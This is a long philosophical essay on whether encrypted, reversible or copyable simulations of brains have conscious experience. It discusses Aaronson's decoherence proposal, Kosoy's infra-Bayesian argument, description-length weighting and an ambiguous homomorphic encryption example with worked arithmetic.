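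Aaronson therefore also requires that the system lack a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has this layer if an outside observer could, in principle, measure large-scale facts about it without destroying it and use them to predict its behaviour very accurately. Any quantum randomness would appear only as noise with known statistics. A laptop has such a layer because the voltages in its transistors don't depend on the jostling of individual molecules, so its heat doesn't affect what it computes. Someone could read off the voltages, set up a second laptop the same way, and predict how the first would respond to any input.

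A Geiger counter also has a clean layer, though this is less obvious because it amplifies single quantum events into audible clicks. Two counters pointed at identical sources will click at different moments, but the clicks follow the same calculable statistics. An observer can therefore treat the randomness as something the counter detects, not as part of the counter.

Nobody knows whether a scan of someone's neurons and synapses would be enough to predict what that person will do. The firing of a neuron is a large-scale event, but processes inside the cell constantly disturb it, and neuroscientists often model these disturbances as random noise. Prediction might require details that nobody could measure without irreparably damaging the brain. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. If your future choices depend on such states, nobody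 can make a reliable copy of you.

Scientific evidence could therefore prove the proposal wrong. Aaronson said that if researchers found a clean layer in the brain, he would give up the proposal and consider the computational view vindicated. A decade later, in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, he still called the question wide open. He wrote in the comments on that 2024 post that anyone can make a digital computation reversible by saving the previous state and returning to it, but that we don't know whether biological processes allow the same.

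The requirement doesn't favour biological brains over computers. Aaronson imagined computers whose parts, like neurons, would be sensitive to microscopic accidents. He suggested that such machines might be conscious, though no two would be exactly alike, and compared them to artisanal furniture. A reader found this unsatisfying because it would rule out a mind engineered well enough to withstand stray photons and small faults, while a less robust one might qualify.

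### The encrypted brain and the undone brain

The two requirements exclude different machines.

| System | Irreversible decoherence? | Clean digital abstraction layer? | Could it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop simulating a brain, encrypted or not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laptop running the simulation forward, then backward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantum computer simulating a brain, then undoing the run | No | Makes no difference | No |
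| Living brain | Yes | Unknown | Only if it has no such layer |

On this view, encrypting a simulation on an ordinary computer doesn't affect whether it is conscious. Anyone can copy the ciphertexts and the evaluation key to a second machine, perform the same operations, and get the same next ciphertexts, without being able to read them. The encrypted machine is as easy to copy and predict as the unencrypted one, so neither would be conscious.

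Aaronson gave a different reason. He considered an attempt to encrypt a brain simulation of the kind that might be conscious, which amplifies microscopic fluctuations as it runs. He pointed out that we can't assume those fluctuations are encrypted. They are "in the clear", so they leak information, and the thought experiment might no longer work.

This is his briefest verdict, and it leaves a gap. Many encryption schemes let anyone encrypt with a public key, so the machine could encrypt each fluctuation as it came in, but by then the surroundings might already carry a record of it. It's less clear how much that record would reveal. An onlooker who had noted every fluctuation would know some of the random influences on the brain but not the state they acted on, like someone who hears every dice roll in a board game but never sees the board. The argument suggests that such a mind couldn't be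 completely encrypted, but it doesn't show that anyone could read its thoughts.

The undone brain is a simpler case. To simulate a brain with a transformation U and then undo the simulation with U⁻¹, the programmers have to prevent decoherence throughout. They would use quantum error correction, which spreads the information in each logical qubit over many physical qubits so that a few stray interactions can't reveal or ruin it. Aaronson asked whether the brain has the same thoughts a second time during U⁻¹. If the programmers succeed, his criterion implies that the brain has no conscious experience during either U or U⁻¹, because the simulation never decoheres. He was willing to say the same of an atrocity if someone could reverse every physical trace of it.

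### The Vaidman brain

Another of Aaronson's puzzles uses a quantum method for learning a program's output while hardly running it. The method adapts the Vaidman bomb, a thought experiment about a package that may contain a bomb, which explodes if anyone checks for it.

In quantum mechanics, a device can be in a superposition of checking and not checking. Each option has an amplitude, and the option's probability is the square of that amplitude. The device starts with a small amplitude ε for checking and repeats the procedure about 1/ε times.

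If there is no bomb, nothing disturbs the superposition. Each round adds roughly another ε to the amplitude, until the device is very likely to be in the "checking" state. If there is a bomb, an explosion would decohere the superposition, so the amplitude can't build up from round to round. Each round has only an ε² chance of setting the bomb off, and the total chance is about

(1/ε) × ε² = ε.

With ε = 0.001, the device needs about a thousand rounds. If there is a bomb, each round has a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off, so the total chance is about one in a thousand. The final state of the device shows whether there is a bomb, almost always without an explosion.

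The operators could replace the bomb with a simulation of your brain and ask it a yes-or-no question. They can set up the experiment so that they learn a yes answer even though the total probability that the simulation ever ran is only ε. Were you conscious only in the small part of the quantum state where the simulation ran, or was the whole system conscious?

A reader suggested using the Vaidman method to find out whether a plan would make people miserable. Simulating those people in enough detail might itself cause misery, but the method would give the answer with almost no chance of doing so. Aaronson replied that the amplitude might not matter. If a simulated person suffers whenever the simulation runs in any branch, however small its amplitude, a thousand rounds would be a thousand times worse than one ordinary run.

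The proposal removes the dilemma because the method works only if the simulation stays in superposition without decohering, so the simulated person isn't conscious in any branch. In his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson applied the same reasoning to Wigner's friend, a person whom an outside experimenter puts into a superposition of seeing two different results. He concluded that there would be nothing it was like to be the friend, at least while the experiment lasted.

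### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms from random fluctuations in the distant future of the universe, with false memories of a life like yours. Most would last just long enough for a single thought. The probability of one forming at any given time is tiny, but if the universe lasts for ever, they will form infinitely often, and you might conclude that you are probably one. Aaronson argued that if experience requires irreversible decoherence, Boltzmann brains have no experiences, so you can't be one.

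A reader objected that chance could also produce a larger fluctuation that lasted long enough to make records. One of Aaronson's two replies came from the physicists Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack, who argued that the late universe will stay in one unchanging quantum state. Measuring that state could turn up a Boltzmann brain, but nobody would be there to measure it, so no brain would form.

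His other reply was that the fluctuations a conscious system amplifies must date back to the very early universe. Aaronson explained in 2016 that if someone knew the complete quantum state of everything that could have influenced you, at any one time in the past, they could predict and copy you. So you are truly unpredictable only if no one knows that state for any time back to the beginning of the universe. A Boltzmann brain has no such connection to the early universe, however long it lasts.

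This reply has a consequence that is hard to accept. A large enough fluctuation could match a living person and their surroundings atom for atom, for years. The reply implies that the person would have experiences and the duplicate wouldn't, solely because of events billions of years before either existed.

### A case built on solved puzzles

Aaronson said he had no convincing a priori argument for the proposal. He could have appealed to our sense of time passing, which seems to be tied to the second law of thermodynamics, but he rested the case on the number of puzzles the proposal would resolve. Besides those above, it would explain why you shouldn't agree to die on Earth because someone has emailed a description of your brain to Mars. It also implies that a computer running a simulation three times to catch errors could produce three minds only if the three runs were tied to different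 decoherence events.

One reader doubted this argument because many of the puzzles about which observer you are also arise for minds that nobody can copy exactly. For example, you could wonder whether you were one of many brains in vats even if each brain was slightly different. The reader thought ruling out copies would remove some cases but leave the underlying problem. Aaronson replied that copies make the problem much worse. Without them, you can refuse to think of yourself as a random pick from a large group of observers. But if copies exist, you can hardly leave out observers whose experiences are identical to yours.

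He may be right about that, but it doesn't show that brains can't be copied. A true theory of experience could still leave us with unpleasant puzzles about copies. The puzzles are a reason to study the proposal, but the evidence for it would have to come from physics and neuroscience.

### Whether anything is truly irreversible

The objection that Aaronson called obvious is that nothing may be irreversible in the required sense. The microscopic laws behind Landauer's limit never destroy information, as *Back to the Future* (2018) stresses in its case for reversible computers. Breaking an egg therefore only scatters the traces of its earlier state. If a perfectly reflecting boundary surrounded the solar system, as in the anti-de Sitter universes that physicists often study, everything that left the Earth would eventually come back. The branches of the quantum state would separate and recombine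 without end, and on this view nobody inside could ever have been conscious.

Aaronson replied that we don't seem to live in such a universe. Observations since 1998 indicate that ours has a positive cosmological constant, which makes its expansion accelerate. Light leaving the Earth carries records of what you did toward a horizon beyond which nobody here can ever retrieve them. He suggested that this is what "irreversible" means, and noted that the physicists Raphael Bousso and Leonard Susskind had explored a similar idea. If cosmologists changed their minds about the expansion, he would conclude that his proposal had failed, not that people had never been conscious.

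A reader also pointed out that physicists can sometimes restore a quantum system in the laboratory by gaining more control over its surroundings, which suggests that decoherence is irreversible only because our control is limited. Aaronson agreed completely, and said this was why he had turned to cosmology. But he admitted that he didn't know whether future technology could restore a burnt book to its exact quantum state, and he saw little difference between books and brains in this respect. So it isn't certain that ordinary human thought meets his condition, even in an expanding universe.

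Under his answer, whether a system meets the condition today also depends on the far future. To be certain that it did, you might have to wait billions of years to see whether the light ever came back. Aaronson thought this was tolerable because the fundamental laws of physics don't mention consciousness, so no physical event today would depend on the distant future. In 2016 he added that the dependence would be a fatal problem if we needed to know which things were conscious to answer ordinary questions in physics.

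That avoids a problem for physics, but it doesn't help much with experience. If you have a toothache this morning, it's hard to believe that whether it hurts depends on the path some light takes a billion years from now.

### The photon and the mirror

Suppose a large quantum computer simulates a mind in perfect isolation, so that by Aaronson's criterion it isn't conscious. Then one photon escapes into space. A reader called Wolfgang asked whether that photon would suddenly make the computer conscious.

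Aaronson said that the escape of a single photon wouldn't be enough to make a system conscious, because decoherence is only a necessary condition and one photon carries away too little information to matter. That leaves open how many photons would be enough. One reader preferred to treat decoherence as a scale of consciousness instead of a sharp line, which Aaronson called a very fair reaction.

In Wolfgang's improved version of the example, enough photons leave the computer to satisfy the proposal, but they travel down a channel with a movable mirror at the end. Depending on its position, the mirror either sends the photons back, which restores the computer's isolation, or lets them escape forever. A radioactive device sets the mirror's position at random, with equal chances. The question is whether the computer is then conscious half the time.

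Aaronson replied that the computer probably isn't conscious in either case. In his view, if someone has set up a system so that they could restore its isolation, that is a clue that it has no experience, even if the photons happen to escape. He also holds that a program someone could copy and predict perfectly isn't conscious, whether or not anyone ever makes the copy.

The condition now concerns what could happen rather than what does. That isn't strange in itself, since Chalmers also ties implementation to what a machine would have done in other circumstances, but his conditions concern the machine, whereas the mirror could be far away from it. Aaronson accepted that his proposal would be wrong if aliens could seal off the Earth and make everything on it reversible without doing anything invasive to our brains, because we know that we are conscious. He doubted that they could, since real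 mirrors would leak or fall apart long before the quantum state inside had recombined.

### The reversible room

Another reader, Luke Somers, described an irreversible process inside a larger reversible one. A quantum computer simulates a person, Alice, and a large room around her. As Alice thinks, she takes in bits set to 0 from the room and gives back bits that may be 0 or 1. The returned bits are her waste heat, and she would die if she had to take in too many of them. Her thinking is irreversible for her, but Alice and the room together evolve reversibly.

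After a while, a quantum coin flip determines whether the operators let the room's waste escape into space, which makes Alice's irreversible steps permanent, or run Alice and the room backward to the start. The events before the flip are the same in both cases, so Somers concluded that Alice can't have been conscious in one and not in the other.

Aaronson didn't answer this objection, but his reply about the mirror suggests he could say that Alice wasn't conscious in either case, because the operators were able to reverse the run in both. This answer is consistent but hard to accept. Alice thinks and sheds heat exactly as she would if the room had been open to space all along, yet whether she has experiences would depend on whether the operators could have kept the room closed.

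Somers proposed that to be conscious, a mind only needs to get rid of entropy locally, whatever happens to that entropy later. People sealed inside a reflecting boundary would then be conscious until their own waste heat killed them. This keeps the link between experience and the arrow of time without making experience depend on the distant future. However, it loses much of the appeal of Aaronson's proposal, because the puzzles about undone minds return. If the operators undo Alice's run, she was still conscious before they did so.

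Somers also assumed that Aaronson would count Alice as conscious if her waste always escaped. But Alice is a program that works like an ordinary computer, so her clean digital abstraction layer would rule her out on his view even then. The example would avoid this problem if the operators loaded her starting state from a living brain by quantum teleportation, which transfers a quantum state without revealing it and destroys the original. Nobody could then copy Alice, but the operators could still run her backward, because applying U⁻¹ doesn't require knowing the state it acts on.

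### Conscious to whom?

Several people told Aaronson after his talk that they would accept the proposal if he made it relative to an observer. On that version, if our universe were a simulation and the aliens running it could copy and rewind us, they shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious. Aaronson was happy with this version. He suspects that questions about which things are conscious are really questions about what we should value. If aliens showed him that they could copy, predict and rewind him, he would agree that he was an automaton and that their ethics need not take him into account.

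One reader couldn't accept Aaronson's relative version of the view, because "Am I conscious?" seems to be a factual question with an obvious answer. This objection is serious. A doctor's evidence affects whether the doctor should treat a patient as being in pain, but not whether the patient is in pain. Aaronson replied to a similar complaint that you and I are clearly conscious as things stand, but that it's far from clear we would still be conscious if someone could copy and reverse us.

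### What simulated people would say

A digital copy of your brain would talk about its experiences just as you do. If it has none, your own experiences seem to play no part in what you say about them. Aaronson replied that once we could run the copy's code on a second computer and watch it give exactly the same answers, we would come to see the copy as no more conscious than a book. But he is predicting our reactions, which could be mistaken.

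Dan Haffey, another reader, suggested raising simulated people from infancy without ever mentioning consciousness, to see whether they come up with the idea themselves. Aaronson called this the toughest question so far and proposed using two groups. One group would believe they were ordinary humans, while the other would know they were programs and could copy themselves.

If neither group ever became puzzled about consciousness, that would be evidence that brains have something special. Aaronson agreed that his proposal would be severely weakened if both groups said the same range of things about consciousness as humans do. He expected something in between, with those who believed they were human writing the same books about consciousness that we do, and those who knew they were programs saying something very different. But a functionalist could explain that result too, since conscious people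 might well change their views about themselves after meeting their own copies.

### Other routes to irreversibility

*Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) argues for a stronger claim than Aaronson's, that conscious states must be irreversible and arise only once it's too late to reverse them. According to the paper, copies of a conscious state at different points in space and time would contradict special relativity, so nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state. A reversible state could be repeated, since someone could undo it and run it again. The paper uses the irreversibility of conscious states to argue that replacing Wigner's friend with a conscious computer wouldn't rescue the experiment.

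This argument depends entirely on the claim about relativity. A functionalist would answer that two copies are two people in the same kind of state, each with their own experience. No signal has to pass between them, just as none has to pass between two distant clocks that show the same time.

Irreversibility can also limit minds without being a condition of experience. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a paper on the long-term future of life, argues that no organism can compute reversibly for ever, because living things can't stay in thermal equilibrium with the cosmic background radiation indefinitely. Their computing eventually becomes irreversible and uses at least about kT of energy per step. If thinking is computing, no mind can go on having new thoughts for ever, but a mind that only needed to run for an hour could still do so reversibly.

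## The view that a hidden computation counts for less or for nothing

Under Aaronson's proposal, neither an encrypted nor an unencrypted mind has experiences if it runs on an ordinary computer. Other people accept that ordinary computers could host minds but think encryption makes a difference. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that someone uploaded in encrypted form without the key would experience nothing. A milder position is that the encrypted mind has experiences, but they carry very little weight because it takes so much information to pick them out of the noise.

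### When a universe runs a program

Kosoy's argument uses a theory of how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it, which she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Physics describes particles and fields, but the agent's only evidence is what reaches its eyes or cameras, so it needs some way to connect the two. In their solution, which Kosoy explained in a 2022 interview (Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*), the agent knows its own source code. It searches a hypothetical universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

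An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions over the ways the world might be, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses. It judges each plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

To find itself, the agent needs a test for whether a universe runs a given program. Chalmers's test compares the parts of a machine with the parts of a program. Kosoy and Appel instead check whether physical facts depend on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 1 if some enormous number is prime and 0 if it isn't, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent works out what it would expect to happen physically in each case. If the two expectations are identical, nothing it knows of depends on the output, so it has no reason to think the program runs. If they don't overlap, the physical facts reveal the output,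 and the program definitely runs.

There are also cases in between. Suppose a computer is going to run the program and light a lamp if the number is prime, but it has a one-in-five chance of failing to start. If the output is 1, the lamp lights with probability 0.8. If the output is 0, it certainly stays dark. The distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ (|0.8 − 0| + |0.2 − 1|) = 0.8.

The probability that the program doesn't run is at most 1 − d, or 0.2, which matches the computer's chance of failing to start.

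Whether a number is prime is a fixed fact, so asking what would happen if the answer were different makes sense only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't know it. The test therefore depends on what the agent knows, which is why encryption can affect the result.

### Kosoy's argument about Alice

*On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, a 2022 blog post by Aaronson, includes a story about a woman called Alice who uploads herself in encrypted form to read emails that she can't decrypt. In a comment on the post, Kosoy said she thinks it should be possible to prove that Alice has no experiences inside the encryption, and she sketched the proof informally.

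She starts from the claim that Alice experiences an input, such as the text of an email, exactly when the universe runs the program "Alice" on that input. The universe runs a program exactly when its physical history would have been different if the program's output had been different. Alice judges this with her own model of the world, which combines her knowledge of physics and mathematics. For example, if she knows Maxwell's equations, her model links the output of a program that solves them to how real electromagnetic fields behave.

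Encryption breaks this link. Suppose the simulated Alice will either smile or frown at an email. Without the key, the real Alice can't work out how the numbers in the machine's memory would differ between the two cases, and she expects them to look random either way. According to her model, nothing physical depends on what the program does. The universe therefore doesn't run it, and she shouldn't expect to experience anything after the upload. Kosoy allows a possible exception if Alice knows the key or if her mind is powerful enough to find it by brute force.

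The sketch leaves out a difficult step. The distance d in the lamp example uses exact probabilities. By that standard the encrypted memory isn't random, because the evaluation key and ciphertexts it contains together generally determine every hidden bit. The same memory contents can't go with both a smile and a frown, so d is 1 and the program definitely runs. To reach Kosoy's conclusion, the theory would have to treat two expectations as the same whenever the agent can't feasibly tell them apart. Kosoy and Appel mention limits on computing power only as a subject for future work.

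Whether a program counts as running can also depend on whose knowledge is used. If Alice's friend Bob has the key, the machine's memory depends on Alice's program according to his model but not according to hers. Kosoy and Appel suggested that there might still be an objective fact about which programs run, because an agent's knowledge is part of the physical universe. When one agent learns something, other agents who know this should agree that the universe now contains that information. They left the details open.

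If they are right, Bob's key could be enough to give Alice experiences, even if he keeps it in another galaxy. Alice doesn't know the key, but she knows that applying it to the machine's memory would reveal a smile in one case and a frown in the other. That is a physical difference between the two histories, and checking it takes little computation. Destroying the key might not remove the difference, because the universe's history would still include the time when the key existed. Kosoy's sketch covers only the computer, so it doesn't address this possibility.

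The exception for an Alice who knows the key creates another problem. If a scheme encrypts its key under itself, the operators can give the encrypted key to the simulation as an input, and a simulated Alice who has experiences would see the key unencrypted. She would then know the key, and qualify for the exception, if and only if she has experiences. The exception is therefore consistent with her having experiences and with her having none. Kosoy probably means the Alice who is deciding whether to upload, since the conclusion is about what Alice should expect. But then an Alice who memorised the key beforehand could have experiences during the run while one who didn't would have none, although the machine would perform the same operations on equally random-looking numbers.

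Kosoy guessed that people inside black holes have no experiences either, because it may be infeasible to work out from outside what happens to them. Itai Bar-Natan, another reader of Aaronson's post, pointed out that denying experience to people inside real black holes is awkward for anyone who thinks cosmological horizons are essentially the same as black hole horizons. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies beyond our horizon, and it would be strange if their inhabitants stopped having experiences because we had lost contact with them.

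### What the 2025 revision changes

Kosoy's verdict was stronger than the 2021 theory allowed, because under that theory an agent can be certain that a program runs but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel explained that a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further programs. Alice could therefore conclude only that there might be nobody there.

In practice, she would still treat the upload as death. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, and under the 2021 theory the worst case for a selfish agent is that its program stops affecting the universe. This also meant that any life was at least as good as no life. Kosoy and Appel called this odd, since people can imagine lives they would rather not have.

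A 2025 revision, again using Kosoy's mathematics, removes both restrictions by keeping only the possibilities in which physics reveals as little as possible about the outputs of programs. An agent can now conclude that a program isn't running, and can prefer no life to a terrible one. The revision therefore keeps the verdict on Alice and lets Kosoy state it outright. But it still uses exact probabilities, so it doesn't supply the missing step about limited computing power.

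The revision also makes it easier to see the flaw in the verdict, which treats an observer's ignorance as evidence that nothing is there. Under the new rule, an agent that knows nothing about how programs relate to physics will conclude that they aren't related at all. If it then learns a program's output, it can switch to concluding that the program is running. Alice's ignorance of the key likewise becomes a reason to deny that anyone is inside the machine.

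### Weighing a mind by the length of its description

In 2014, a LessWrong commenter wrote that an encrypted mind is conscious but that its measure falls exponentially with the size of the decryption key. The measure of an experience is the weight a theory gives it when adding up or comparing amounts of experience. Here the weight is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that picks out the experience, so each extra bit halves the weight.

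This way of weighting observers is the basis of UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai originated it on a mailing list, and Hal Finney, who had defended the puzzle about reversible minds in 2001, wrote brief summaries of it. Under UDASSA, your chance of being a particular observer is proportional to that observer's weight. The weight doesn't affect how intense an experience is, so a toothache hurts an observer with a low weight as much as it would hurt anyone else.

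A program that picks out a simulated mind has to specify the laws of physics, the location of the computer, and a way of reading the computer's states as thoughts. Paul Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* applies this to a computer two atoms thick that someone splits into two thinner ones, each running the same simulation. Picking out either copy now takes an extra bit to specify which half it is in, so each copy has half the original weight and the total stays the same. On this view it matters what a mind runs on, and Christiano considers this an advantage.

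For an encrypted mind, the program also needs a decryption procedure and the key. A key of 128 random bits multiplies the weight by 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. About 3 × 10³⁸ encrypted lives would then equal the weight of one unencrypted life, even before counting the length of the decryption procedure. Someone who accepted this would have almost as much reason as Kosoy to refuse an encrypted upload.

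The 2014 commenter liked this kind of weighting because it seemed to solve several puzzles. For example, you can expect not to be a Boltzmann brain because it takes far more bits to locate one random fluctuation than to derive your brain from the laws of physics. In a comment on Celene's 2026 post, another LessWrong reader said that a highly encrypted brain is hard to locate for the same reason. Neither worked out the case in detail.

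### Finding the key by brute force

The size of the penalty depends on facts that seem irrelevant to the mind. In Gentry's sample settings for the whole-number scheme, a security level of 128 requires a key of 16,384 bits. If the key holder chose those bits by tossing a coin, writing the key down takes about 16,384 bits. If the key holder generated them from a random 128-bit seed with a short standard program, the seed and the program are enough to specify the key. Machines using these two keys would do the same kind of arithmetic and hide the mind about equally well, but the mind hidden with the seed-generated key would have roughly 2¹⁶²⁵⁶ times the weight of the other.

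A program doesn't have to contain the key, because it can try every possible key until one works. With a wrong key, the decrypted values soon break the rules of the simulation, as they did with 89 instead of 101 in the earlier example. The machine also needs the evaluation key to run, and the evaluation key determines the secret key, so a complete description of the machine contains all the information needed to find the secret key.

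The instructions for the search are the same length however long the key is. They might not be shorter than a 128-bit key, but they would be much shorter than a key of 16,384 random bits. So if only length matters, the weight stops falling once the key is longer than the instructions, contrary to the commenter's claim.

The search would take about 11 trillion years on a computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit seeds. UDASSA in its basic form ignores running time. One standard way to include it, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is to replace n with n + log₂ t, where t is the number of steps the program takes. A search of 2¹²⁸ steps then adds at most 128 bits, about as many as writing down the seed would. The change also removes the puzzling difference between the two keys, because the penalty now depends on how hard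 the encryption is to break instead of how long the key is.

But before the program can search for the key, it has to compute the history of the universe that contains the machine. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even one step per atom would take far longer than the search. If all these steps count, the search adds almost nothing to log₂ t, and most of the penalty disappears again.

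| What counts | Penalty with a 128-bit seed | Penalty with 16,384 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with the key written down | 128 bits | 16,384 bits |
| Length, with a search allowed | 128 bits or the length of the search instructions, whichever is less | The length of the search instructions |
| Length and the time spent reading the mind | Up to about 128 bits | Up to about 128 bits, plus the search instructions |
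| Length and the time spent on everything, including computing the universe | 128 bits or the length of the search instructions, whichever is less | The length of the search instructions |

A defender who wants the penalty to grow with the strength of the encryption has to count the time it takes to read the mind but not the time it takes to compute the universe. The defender could argue that the universe's history happens anyway, whereas nobody carries out the search needed to read the mind. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the mind's weight depend on how hard the mind would be to read.

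### Whether being hard to find should matter

Those who think encrypted minds count fully reply that how much a mind counts shouldn't depend on how hard it is for others to find. One commenter on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted computations*, a 2022 post about civilisations that run under encryption, wrote that making experiences unrecognisable from outside can't make them nonphysical. Another thought that a good theory of experience should let us determine directly whether any computation, encrypted or not, involves suffering. After all, we often have no idea what an ordinary program does if someone else wrote it.

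The reply to this second reader was that we can usually work out parts of an ordinary program, much as an English speaker can pick up some of a Dutch text, but can't do this with an encrypted program. This is true, but it concerns what we can learn about a program, not whether the program involves suffering.

Some readers wanted to shut down encrypted civilisations for a different reason: the same hardware could support many more unencrypted lives. On this argument, encrypted minds may have experiences like anyone else's and count no less, but they use too much computing.

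Encrypted minds also aren't hidden from everyone. Ben Livengood, commenting on Taylor's argument, noted that the public key needed to run an encrypted computation also lets the operator encrypt new data, though he later doubted that this holds for every scheme. Where it does, the operator could encrypt a second person and put them in the same simulated room as Alice. That person could find Alice by looking around, but couldn't report back to the operator.

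A defender of description-length weighting can answer that the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on whether anyone is observing the computation. Functionalists also need some way to avoid finding minds everywhere. With a complicated enough translation, someone could match the motions of a waterfall to the states of a brain, but few people think this shows that the waterfall is conscious.

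A reader of Aaronson's 2022 post argued that encrypted minds are real and waterfall minds aren't, because of the length of the translation each one needs. The translation for a waterfall has to contain all the information about the person, because the water supplies none of it. An encrypted mind needs only a key and a fairly simple procedure, however long the person lives. Description length can therefore help to decide whether a mind is there without also reducing the mind's weight by a factor of 10³⁹.

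The exponential penalty needs a further argument, and the usual one is that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. But someone who built the encrypted machine already knows which program it runs and where it is, so they have no competing hypotheses to choose between on grounds of simplicity. One person who replied to the 2014 comment warned against projecting one's priors onto the universe. UDASSA's supporters would say that the weights describe how much of each observer exists, not just what to believe, but they need to defend that claim.

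Suppose someone puts up a billboard next to the machine showing all 16,384 bits of the key. Alice would then know the key before uploading, so she would qualify for Kosoy's exception. A program that picks out Alice's experiences could also point to the billboard instead of containing the key or searching for it, which could greatly increase her weight if the time spent reading the mind counts. But if the simulated Alice has a toothache, it is hard to see how the billboard could make her pain matter more, since it has no effect on the machine.

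## The view that encryption shows experience is not computation

A key has no effect on the machine, but it determines how someone reads the machine's memory. Suppose two keys gave different but sensible readings of the same run. One might show a person answering a question, and the other the same person watching a cat. In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Anna Wegloop and Peter Vach describe how to build such a run. They conclude that no program can reliably reproduce the experiences of a particular human being, but leave open whether computers have experiences of some other kind.

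### One run with two readings

Wegloop and Vach imagine a person in a room with a screen, speakers, a camera and a microphone. An input file contains everything the equipment plays to the person, and an output file contains everything it records. A program simulates the person's behaviour perfectly if it turns any input file into the output file the person would have produced.

They want to refute the assumption that a program like this would also have the person's experiences. They test it together with a second assumption that the experiences a run produces depend only on the program and its input, not on where the input came from.

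Suppose someone encrypts a video of a person asking "What is your name?" and someone else, using a different key, encrypts a video of a cat playing with yarn. By design, both get the same ciphertext. The machine runs the encrypted simulation on it once. Decrypting the output with the first key shows the simulated person giving their name, while decrypting it with the second shows them watching the cat.

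If behaviour determines experience, the run produced both the experience of being asked a question and the experience of watching a cat. But there was only one program and one input, so there should be only one answer to what the run felt like. Wegloop and Vach conclude that behaviour doesn't determine experience.

Someone could avoid the contradiction by saying that the ciphertext's origin matters. Wegloop and Vach reply that a random number generator could have produced the same ciphertext, and that nobody would know which origin gave the intended experience. This reply is weaker than the main argument, because not knowing the right origin wouldn't make simulation impossible, and encrypting the intended video is an obvious candidate for that origin.

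They infer that uploading a mind wouldn't preserve its experiences, and that a simulation of someone suffering might be ethically equivalent to a simulation of someone happy. They advise caution about acting on these conclusions, because their argument could be flawed and people are quick to decide that what benefits them causes no suffering.

### The example with keys 3 and 5

Their scheme simplifies Gentry's whole-number scheme by leaving out the small random term. To encrypt a bit x with a prime number p as the key, pick a whole number q and compute

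c = x + pq.

Decryption means taking the remainder when c is divided by p. With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers are enough to encode every pair of bits.

| Ciphertext | Read with key 3 | Read with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The list 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10 therefore means 001110101 to someone with the key 3 and 010110010 to someone with the key 5. Wegloop and Vach put this list through a small logic circuit. The machine computes x AND y as xy, NOT x as 1 − x, and x OR y as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), without using either key.

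| Step | Result | Key 3 | Key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 OR 6 | −69 | 0 | 1 |
| NOT −69 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 AND 16 | 160 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 AND 15 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 OR 240 | −38,000 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT 6 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| −5 AND 10 | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| −50 OR 10 | 460 | 1 | 0 |
| −38,000 AND 460 | −17,480,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 AND −17,480,000 | −1,223,600,000 | 1 | 0 |

Each row obeys the rules of logic under both keys. The final number is 1 for one key holder and 0 for the other, and each is the correct output for the message that person sees.

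Larger keys work too. For any two different primes p₁ and p₂, Euclid's method finds whole numbers a and b such that p₁a + p₂b = 1. The number p₁a reads as 0 under p₁ and 1 under p₂, while p₂b reads as 1 under p₁ and 0 under p₂. For 3 and 5, the equation is 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1, which gives 6 and −5. Adding 15 to −5 gives the 10 in the table.

### Two minds instead of a contradiction

The example works because of the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainders on division by 3 and by 5 together determine its remainder on division by 15, and addition and multiplication act on each remainder separately. The machine could therefore keep only the remainder on division by 15. The four ciphertexts would become 0, 10, 6 and 1, each a label for a different pair of bits, and the final output would become 10. The machine stores two bits in each memory cell, and each multiplication computes two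 ANDs.

A functionalist can therefore say that the machine runs two minds. Each program meets Chalmers's conditions for implementation under its own key. For example, changing a 15 to a 10 flips the bit that one key holder sees without changing the other's, and the circuit would process either value correctly.

The contradiction arose because Wegloop and Vach assumed that the run's experience was only that of the one person. If the run has two experiences, each key holder is right that one of them exists but would be wrong to conclude that it is the only one.

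Wegloop and Vach also point out that their machine could hold two video calls in the steps normally needed for one, by feeding each output back in as part of the next input. Each caller could talk to a simulated person who remembered that caller's earlier remarks but knew nothing of the other conversation. It would be natural to say the machine was simulating two people.

Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, for instance if a powerful computer runs two AI programs at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, thinks this possibility counts against functionalism. He describes a gate with two inputs that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate if 1 means "above 5 volts" and an OR gate if 1 means "above 2.5 volts". Shagrir argues that a system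 built from such gates could run two complex programs at once, each sufficient for a mind if functionalism is true.

One could try to rule out the extra mind by saying that a system has only the mind that goes with the most detailed program it implements. Shagrir finds this arbitrary, because people would then lose the minds they have if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

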